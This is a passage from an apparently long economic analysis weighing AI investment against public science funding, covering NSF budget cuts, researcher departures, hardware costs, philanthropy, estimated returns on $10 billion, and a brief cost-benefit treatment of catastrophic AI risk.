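which gives s = 0.36. The results are therefore what one would expect if coding were about a third of the work, with the rest going to things like design, testing and deciding what to build. Each release may also contain more than it used to, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Research papers probably have a similar problem, but nobody can count the discoveries in them as easily as downloads.

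### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to show that AI produced discoveries as well as papers. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Journalists and economists cited the paper widely because it appeared to trace AI's effect from ideas to products in a real laboratory.

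Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, had praised the work. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned whether the laboratory and its tool could have worked as the paper described. Acemoglu and Autor took these concerns to MIT, which reviewed the work internally. In May 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It did not explain what the review had found, citing student privacy rules. The paper's numbers are not reliable evidence, including those behind its often-repeated finding that the best scientists gained the most from AI.

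There is no randomised evidence on how AI affects discovery in a physical laboratory. The closest substitute is probably Hill and Stein's (2026) study of AlphaFold, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They compared proteins whose shape was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose shape was already known. Basic research on the previously unknown shapes rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others, so AlphaFold drew scientists towards neglected proteins. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, perhaps because AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none instead of drawing people to areas that already had plenty.

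Hill and Stein found almost no change in the overall rate at which laboratories measure protein structures. The 40 percent increase among AlphaFold's users that the Innovation Growth Lab reported may therefore be due more to who uses AlphaFold than to what it does. Hill and Stein also found no sign so far that companies in early-stage drug development have turned to the newly predicted proteins. That may take longer, since a drug project usually starts years after the basic research behind it.

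A company could still run the experiment that the disowned paper described. It would need to give AI tools to randomly chosen teams of scientists, count the materials that other laboratories could reproduce, and let outsiders see the data.

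## Whether AI spending comes at the expense of public science

AI could speed up many projects and still slow science as a whole if it took money, people or equipment away from laboratories, an effect economists call crowding out. Of these, money is the least likely to be taken, because if AI companies did not exist, their investors would put their money into other businesses, not the NSF. AI investment is more likely to take money from companies that turn science into products. AI startups received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, according to the data company Crunchbase, and some of that might otherwise have gone to biotechnology.

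A government does have to choose between AI and other research unless it taxes or borrows more, because it cannot give a biologist the money it spends on an AI supercomputer.

### The American budgets for 2026 and 2027

In May 2025, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026. Hiar (2025), in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*, called this a cut of nearly 57 percent, which fits a comparison with the 2024 budget. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) gave 55.8 percent, which fits a comparison with 2025. Congress instead gave the agency $8.75 billion, less than 1 percent below the year before. All five agencies that the Congressional Research Service examined received more than the president had requested.

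The president asked for almost the same cut again. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) totals $3.96 billion, 55 percent below 2026, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. The agency expected to make 2,900 new awards, compared with 7,400 planned for 2025, and to fund 7 percent of research proposals instead of 18 percent.

Other agencies would also lose money. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) lists proposed cuts of 47 percent to NASA's science programmes and 13 percent to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, and no funding for the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The NIH would get $41.2 billion. CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) implies that this is a 15 percent cut, though news reports gave 10 or 13 percent.

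Congress has again resisted, but the two chambers disagree on how much. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve $7 billion for the NSF (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate's draft, released in November, has about $8.83 billion (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). The House figure is 20 percent below the 2026 level, and the Senate figure is 1 percent above it. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the House committee backed a 17 percent cut to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate draft has a modest increase. The House committee would even raise the Office of Science's budget by $125 million, to $8.53 billion, according to *Appropriations Update*, a Duke University newsletter.

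Fiscal 2027 began in October without a final budget. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, and in early December Congress had not agreed on what would follow. Democrats will lead the next Senate, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), so a delay into the new year would probably not hurt the NSF.

An approved budget does not guarantee that scientists get the money. By mid-April 2026, the NSF had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number by that date, and the NIH had made about 10,000 awards instead of the usual 18,000. In July, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, according to Kovac. He said he did not know the details, but that the agency had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. The White House budget office can also delay money that Congress has approved, according to Scientific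 American. Total federal research spending is still about $200 billion, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Is Dismantling the U.S. Scientific Research Machine* (2026).

The NSF's budget problems also began before the AI boom. Widder (2026) calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that, after inflation, the agency's 2026 budget is almost exactly what it was in 2006 and about 14 percent below its 2020 peak. Four times in twenty years, Congress set out to double the budget but never provided the money. Most of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so competition from AI cannot be the main reason for the NSF's budget problems.

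### How AI did in the same budgets

The White House promised to maintain research on AI and quantum technology in both years. But the NSF's figures for 2027 show cuts to both fields, though smaller than the cuts to most other fields. The rows in the table overlap because the NSF counts some projects under both a topic and a department.

| NSF spending | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
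| Artificial intelligence | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |
| Quantum information science | $365 million | $231 million | −37% |
| Computer science department | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences department | $1,548 million | $515 million | −67% |
| Biology department | $795 million | $225 million | −72% |
| Engineering department | $738 million | $185 million | −75% |
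| Whole agency, without the icebreaker | $8,826 million | $3,963 million | −55% |

If the NSF's AI funding had fallen by 55 percent, like the agency's total budget, it would have been $433 million. Protecting it therefore cost other fields about $222 million, less than 5 percent of the $4.9 billion the agency would lose. Even ending all AI research at the NSF would have offset only about 13 percent of the agency's total cut.

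The shift is clearer at the Department of Energy. The request includes $1.2 billion for its new Office of AI and Quantum, mostly known for supercomputers at two national laboratories, while the Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion. The $1.2 billion comes from a 2021 infrastructure law rather than from the Office of Science's budget, though Congress could still have let the department spend it on something else. Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science* quotes an analyst who said the administration also planned to raise spending on applied AI research at the energy and defence departments.

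The most direct transfer is the $5 billion that agencies committed in July to AI for science, including the Genesis Mission. Kratsios told Congress that it would come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. If those budgets do not grow, other research will have to shrink, although some of the money will pay for experiments and data that scientists wanted anyway.

Protecting AI research while cutting other research may also harm AI. Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, compare this to buying a world-class supercomputer and giving it no meaningful problems to solve. They note that AI depends on research that budgets do not label as AI, such as work on networks, programming languages and data management. The later budget request for 2027 supports their point, since it would cut the NSF's computer science department about twice as deeply as its AI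 research.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials justified the cuts by citing tight budgets and objections to certain programs, not by saying that AI had made research grants unnecessary. In 2025, the White House said it wanted to end NSF research on climate change, clean energy and "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences." NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* web page cites a "constrained fiscal environment" and the elimination of "woke and weaponized grant programs."

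The Union of Concerned Scientists, which objects to the cuts, reports in *The President's FY27 Budget Request* that the administration also cited the national debt. R&D accounts for $33.7 billion of the $73 billion the president wants to cut from domestic programmes. But the same request would raise defence spending by $445 billion, according to Buntz, about 13 times what the R&D cuts would save. Concern about debt therefore cannot explain the whole budget, and defence competes with science for far more public money than AI does.

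Kratsios has come closer to linking AI spending with public science funding. In an October 2026 interview summarised by Donovan, he argued that the private sector should play a bigger role in science and that scientists must adapt to AI to stay relevant. He was arguing for a change in what the government funds, but this could later become an argument for funding less, especially if voters come to believe that AI companies will make the discoveries anyway.

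### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments are trying to pay for both. The British government plans to spend £86 billion on R&D over four years, with annual spending reaching £22.6 billion by 2029–30. UK Research and Innovation, its main funding agency, has £38.6 billion to spend over that period and has set aside £1.6 billion for AI.

Even so, in early 2026 the council that funds British particle physics and astronomy told researchers to expect about 30 percent less grant money. It needed to save £162 million by 2029–30, and blamed the rising cost of energy, facilities and international subscriptions. The AI money averages £400 million a year, and about two-fifths of that would have covered the saving. The agency chose to protect AI over physics, although AI did not cause the shortfall.

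In July 2025, the European Commission proposed €175 billion for the EU's 2028–2034 research programme, up from about €93.5 billion for the current seven-year programme. The Commission also wants to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. National governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on the research budget, and they often reduce what the Commission asks for.

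China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan ($500 billion) on R&D in 2024. About 250 billion yuan ($35 billion) of this went to basic research, about 10 percent more than in 2023. In 2025, the central government raised its own science budget by 10 percent, to 398 billion yuan, and also set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI companies. At market exchange rates, China still spends much less on basic research than the United States, but its total R&D spending has grown more than twice as fast, according to AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026).

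These countries' budgets suggest that a government can support AI without halving its main science agency. The United States is the exception, even though its government has the least need to fund AI because its companies spend the most on it.

### Researchers who leave universities

Private AI spending can still harm public science by drawing researchers away from universities. In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada were about as likely to join a university as a company. By 2022, 71 percent went to companies and 20 percent to universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The share of new AI faculty who came from companies also fell, from 13 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2022. These figures mostly predate the AI boom, so the imbalance may now be larger.

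Universities cannot match what AI companies pay top researchers. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth $100 million or more. The average NSF research grant that year paid $192,400 annually, so $100 million would have funded about 520 grants for a year.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, provides the best-known evidence on what universities lose when AI professors leave for companies. It covers departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. This fits the argument that training is one of the main benefits of public research. However, startups are only one measure, and professors may leave departments that are already getting worse.

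A researcher who leaves a university may still contribute to science. At Anthropic, Levent Alpöge produced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, using a model that no university could have afforded to build. Science loses most when a company keeps the work secret or moves someone from an important scientific problem to minor improvements to a chatbot. The loss is mostly limited to computer science, mathematics and nearby fields, because AI companies have little use for most cell biologists or geologists.

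Budget cuts could push far more people out of universities than AI companies have hired from them. Under the 2027 budget request, the NSF would support 13,000 graduate students instead of 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers instead of 4,500. Some of those who lost support would find other funding. Others would join AI companies, and a later study might attribute their departures to the companies' high salaries rather than to the lost grants.

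### Chips, memory and electricity

Scientists also compete with AI companies for computers. Memory manufacturers have shifted production towards the fast memory that AI chips need, and the price of ordinary server memory rose steeply from late 2025. If memory makes up 20 percent of the cost of a university's computing cluster and the price of memory triples, the cluster costs 40 percent more, and the same grant buys only 71 percent as many machines.

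Electricity has a smaller effect so far. In the region of the American grid that stretches from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, power suppliers hold auctions to make sure there will be enough generating capacity. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and the region's independent market monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres. For a supercomputer that draws 20 megawatts, this would add

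20 × ($270 − $29) × 365 = $1.8 million a year

if the utility passed on the full increase. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity itself would cost about $10.5 million, so the increase would add about 17 percent to the bill. That is a nuisance for a large computing centre but trivial next to a 55 percent budget cut.

AI spending also makes some public science harder, because manufacturers now design chips mainly for AI. Simulations of the climate or of exploding stars often need numbers stored with 64 bits, or about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models work well with far less precise numbers. Nvidia's B300 chip, which it began selling in 2025, does 64-bit calculations at about one-thirtieth the speed of the slightly older B200. Software can combine several imprecise calculations into a precise one, but scientists have to adapt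 their programs and may lose some of the speed.

But AI demand has also paid for much faster chips, so it has probably made computing cheaper for scientists who can use low-precision arithmetic, though more expensive for some who need higher precision.

The government could offset part of the higher cost by buying computers for scientists to share. The National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led programme, gives researchers access to computing, data and software. Duffy and Elbaum write that one centre it supports serves thousands of researchers at 200 universities for $10 million a year, while Meta spent an estimated $170 million to train a single model. The 2027 request would continue the programme but cut funding for research infrastructure in the NSF's computer science department from $136 million to $96 million.

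### What AI companies and their founders give back

AI companies put some money into science. In 2025, Nvidia committed $77 million and the NSF $75 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open AI models for scientists. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its database of AlphaFold predictions for free. Such gifts can be worth far more to scientists than they cost the companies.

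The companies' founders have given more. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, set up by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, says it has spent $4 billion on basic science since 2016 and plans to double that over the next decade. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion to cure diseases and protect society from the risks of AI. Spread over ten years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, about half of the proposed cut to the NSF. But much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so how much it can give depends on the company's success.

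Scientific American's *Dear Breakthrough Prize Billionaires* (2025), an opinion piece, urges technology billionaires to go further and fund the research that the government has cancelled. They could afford some of it. Restoring the NSF's budget from $3.96 billion to its 2026 level would cost another $4.8 billion a year. The four largest AI infrastructure companies expect to spend that much on capital investment about every two and a half days in 2026.

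Private gifts are a useful addition to public science but a poor replacement for it, partly because donors may not choose the same research. Nvidia sells the chips that open scientific models run on, so its gift is partly an investment in future customers. Zuckerberg's organisation concentrates on biology, and OpenAI's foundation on disease and AI risk. None of them has an obvious reason to pay for research on glaciers, particle physics or lizard venom. Donors can also change their minds more easily than Congress, which has kept funding the NSF for 75 years.

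Taxes would give the government the money without giving donors control over the research. If AI eventually added $100 billion a year to American companies' taxable profits, the 21 percent federal corporate tax would bring in another $21 billion a year, more than twice the NSF's current budget. But the revenue would go to the Treasury, and Congress would have to decide to spend it on science.

Tax revenue from AI will take time to arrive, because several AI developers still lose money and a July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately. A profitable company that buys $60 billion of chips can cut its tax bill by $12.6 billion in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over six years would cut the bill by $2.1 billion a year. The total deduction is the same either way, but companies that buy more chips each year keep postponing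 some of the tax.

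## What a further ten billion dollars would buy

Suppose Congress found another $10 billion for science. That is more than the National Science Foundation's yearly budget, but the four largest AI infrastructure companies expect to spend about that much on lasting assets every five days in 2026. The estimates of past returns let us work out roughly what the money would do if spent on public research, but the same calculation is much harder for AI.

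### As public research

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that non-defence R&D returns 171 percent a year, so $10 billion spent at once would add about $17 billion to yearly output. Agencies spread their spending over several years, so the table uses the pattern that Fieldhouse and Mertens use for the CHIPS and Science Act, in which a little over half of the money is spent in the first year and most of the rest in the next two. The table also assumes that the research loses 16 percent of its value each year. The low and high columns use the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval for the return, 107 and 222 percent.

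| Year after Congress provides the money | Added output, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.9 billion | $9.4 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 3 | $8.0 billion | $12.7 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 5 | $6.1 billion | $9.7 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 10 | $2.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

The dates are the weakest part of the table. They assume that research is useful as soon as it is funded, which the two economists concede is not necessarily realistic. In their data, the gain in productivity is clearest after eight to 15 years. The lifetime benefits of the $10 billion would be worth about $74 billion today, with a range of $61 billion to $91 billion across their other estimates. The Congressional Budget Office's method gives $76 billion. If every benefit arrived ten years later than the table assumes, the $74 billion would shrink to $38 billion, still almost four times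 the cost.

### The scientific share of AI

For AI, the first question is how much of the money would reach science. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending nearly 8.4 million messages on those subjects. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a total for mid-2025 that comes to about 17.5 billion messages a week. On these figures, about one message in 2,000 concerns advanced science or mathematics.

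Anthropic's figure is about 150 times higher. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that scientific tasks had grown from 6.3 to 7.2 percent of its Claude chatbot's use in eight months.

Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. OpenAI counts a message only if it is research-oriented, concerns mathematics or the hard sciences, and takes graduate-level expertise to answer. Anthropic counts any task typical of a scientific occupation, whoever asks for it, so a student's chemistry homework can qualify. Anthropic (2026) later found that academic papers and mathematics questions were characteristic of coursework.

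OpenAI's figure for science's share also understates science's share of computing, because a hard scientific question takes more computing than a request for a recipe. If it takes 20 times as much, science's share of computing is about 1 percent. The data on individual accounts also omit business customers and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably underrepresent technical work, as OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data* (2026).

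The companies do not publish how they divide their spending between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. The part spent on serving customers has probably grown since, as revenue has. The $5 billion also went to research on AI rather than on subjects such as cancer or batteries.

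If $10 billion were divided in the same way, about $2.9 billion would go to answering users. Between $1.4 million and $206 million of that would be spent on scientific questions, depending on whose estimate of the scientific share one uses. Scientists also benefit from models that companies develop mainly for other customers, so how much faster science goes is a fairer test than how much of the money is spent on scientific questions.

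### How much faster science would have to go

If AI makes researchers 1 percent more productive for a year, the effect is like 1 percent more research for nothing. The speed-up that would match $10 billion of public research is therefore

speed-up = $17.1 billion / (yearly research spending × its return)

How far AI must speed up research to match the return on a further ten billion dollars of public research funding depends on how much research it can help. If it helps all American R&D, which costs $937 billion a year and returns 67 percent by Jones and Summers's estimate, it would have to speed up that work by 2.7 percent for one year. If it helps only basic research, which costs $145 billion a year, and that research returns 171 percent, like other non-defence public research, the speed-up would have to be 6.9 percent.

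If a data centre's chips are useful for five years, the $10 billion has to deliver only a fifth of the speed-up each year.

| What has to happen | Low assumption (all R&D) | High assumption (basic research only) |
|---|---|---|
| The extra $10 billion speeds up research for five years | By 0.5% | By 1.4% |
| All $730 billion of the four companies' spending in 2026 speeds up research for five years | By 40% | By 101% |
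| The extra $10 billion brings AI forward by five days, and that AI multiplies the pace of research | 3-fold | 6-fold |

The second row assumes that every dollar contributes equally. A 40 percent gain matches Anthropic's estimate of what full use of current AI could do for chemistry. But current AI took many years of spending to build, and 2026 spending has to add 40 percent on top of what AI already does. Scientists are also far from making full use of current AI.

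The third row comes closer to showing what the next dollar does. The companies spend about $2 billion a day, so another $10 billion might bring AI progress forward by five days. If the AI that arrives five days early makes all research go three times as fast, science gains ten extra days of work, about as much as the grants would add. If research goes ten times as fast, as Amodei expects for biology, AI spending does far more for science than the grants under either assumption. If slow experiments limit the speedup to a factor of two, the grants do more under both.

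Nobody knows whether $10 billion would buy five days. It could buy less if chip factories are already full, or more if it went to a laboratory with a good idea and too few chips. The calculation counts only American benefits from research and AI, although other countries use both. It also leaves out AI's benefits to accountants and programmers, which is reasonable for a question about science but would be unfair in a judgement of AI spending as a whole.

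### What profits can and cannot show

The profit each investment would make is a poor guide to its value to society. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Their extra profit began at about 7 percent of the benefit and then shrank by about a fifth every year as competitors caught up. An innovation worth $100 million a year to society would earn its maker an extra $7 million in the first year and $2.3 million in the sixth. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

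If AI companies also keep 2.2 percent of the benefits they create, $1 billion of extra profit would imply about $45 billion in benefits. An AI company that never makes a profit could therefore still be very good for the world. However, multiplying any one company's profits by 45 would be a mistake, because Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy over half a century, and some profits come from taking customers from competitors.

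Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They used patents to find which American companies worked on similar technology, and sales to find which competed for the same customers. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all had similar technology, but IBM and Apple competed in computers while Intel and Motorola competed in chips. A company tended to gain when others with similar technology did more research, and to lose when its direct competitors did. To test whether the research caused these gains and losses, the economists used changes in federal and state tax breaks for R&D.

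One estimate puts the social return on company R&D at 55 percent and the private return at 21 percent. At that social rate, $10 billion of ordinary company R&D adds $5.5 billion a year to output, about a third of what Fieldhouse and Mertens find for public research. One likely reason for the gap is that 34 percent of federal non-defence R&D spending goes to basic research, compared with 6 percent of company R&D spending.

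AI research could do better than ordinary company R&D because so many industries can use the results, or worse because several companies are racing to build nearly the same product and each gains partly at the others' expense. The 55 percent figure does not apply to the data centres that serve customers, because those are equipment rather than research.

### Where private money does not go

The usual advice to governments is to fund what investors will not, which here means research grants rather than data centres. Such grants do not seem to replace private money. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that companies' own R&D rises slightly after an increase in non-defence research budgets.

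The same advice can also support public spending on AI. Investors pay for models that suit office workers, and if science is between 0.05 and 7 percent of the use, they have little reason to pay for what only scientists need. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises free access for 100,000 researchers as part of more than $250 million for outside science through 2027, which is generous for a company but about a fortieth of $10 billion.

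A government could buy AI access for everyone else. At $200 a month per person, $10 billion would cover about 4.2 million people for a year, or half of the world's scientists. But many of them already use AI. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, free access to a coding agent raised the share who used it for data analysis by only seven percentage points. If a $10 billion programme likewise turned only 7 percent of researchers into new users, each new user would have to become 39 percent more productive to match the grants under the low assumption, or 99 percent under the high one. The programme would compare better with the grants if it gave people who already use AI much stronger models than they could afford, or computers to train their own.

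Data would probably be a better purchase than subscriptions or chips. AI gets cheaper so fast that a public computing centre is soon out of date, whereas biologists still use protein structures measured in the 1970s. If each new structure cost $100,000, $10 billion would pay for 100,000 of them, compared with the roughly 170,000 from which AlphaFold learned. Biology may now have more pressing needs than more protein structures, but a comparable archive could be very valuable in a field that has none. Creating one would be both public research and spending on AI, so the two options partly overlap.

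### The cost of faster science

The calculation so far has treated faster science as purely good. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether that is right, given that advances in biology may let more people engineer deadly viruses. He first measured the benefits to income and health. By his preferred estimate, the average dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

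Clancy then supposed that a "time of perils" begins, with more frequent and deadlier pandemics, and that faster science makes it begin sooner. The benefits of science still outweigh the harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 percent of people every year. For forecasts, he used a tournament in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists, debated such risks at length. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median specialist gave 10.25 percent. Both groups' forecasts imply yearly deaths well below 0.15 percent. In some versions of the model, the dangers cancel almost a third of the value of science. If the same fraction came off the $74 billion, about $50 billion would be left.

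Accounting for the risk of extinction changes the result. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the specialists are right, and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of life as it is today, slower science is better in one version of the model. Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is a 2014 study in which specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups over the next decade. Their median estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred.

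Even if the specialists are right, he sees a 50 percent chance that the dangerous discoveries already exist, so that slower science would not help, and a 50 percent chance that faster science would bring defences in time. The chance that faster science is a mistake is therefore

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

He acknowledges that this does not settle the matter, because a 6 percent chance of a mistake that ends civilisation could outweigh everything else. He declines to calculate the expected loss because he distrusts models that extend so far beyond experience. He would rather fund faster science and protection against its dangers separately. That is sensible policy, but he bases it on his judgement rather than his model.

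Clancy leaves out the risks from AI because progress in AI comes mostly from AI companies, not academic science. A comparison with AI spending has to include them. It should also count some of the biological risk against AI spending. If the dangerous discoveries already exist and people lack only the skill to use them, a chatbot that teaches the skill does more harm than another biology grant.

The larger risk is that people lose control of very capable AI. Suppose AI spending were as valuable as public research, so that the year's $730 billion brought $5.4 trillion in benefits. Permanently losing all American output, at about $30 trillion a year and the same 7 percent discount rate, would cost about $430 trillion. The year's spending would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of that loss by more than 1.3 percentage points. The extra $10 billion alone would do more harm than good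 if it raised the chance by more than about one in 5,800.

These limits are too generous to AI in one respect, because they put no value on the lives lost or on the rest of the world. They are too strict if the catastrophe would have happened anyway and the money only made it happen sooner, or if better AI helped prevent other disasters. Estimates of the risk vary far more than any of the returns in this comparison, so someone who takes the higher estimates seriously could accept every optimistic forecast about AI and science and still prefer to spend the $10 billion on grants.
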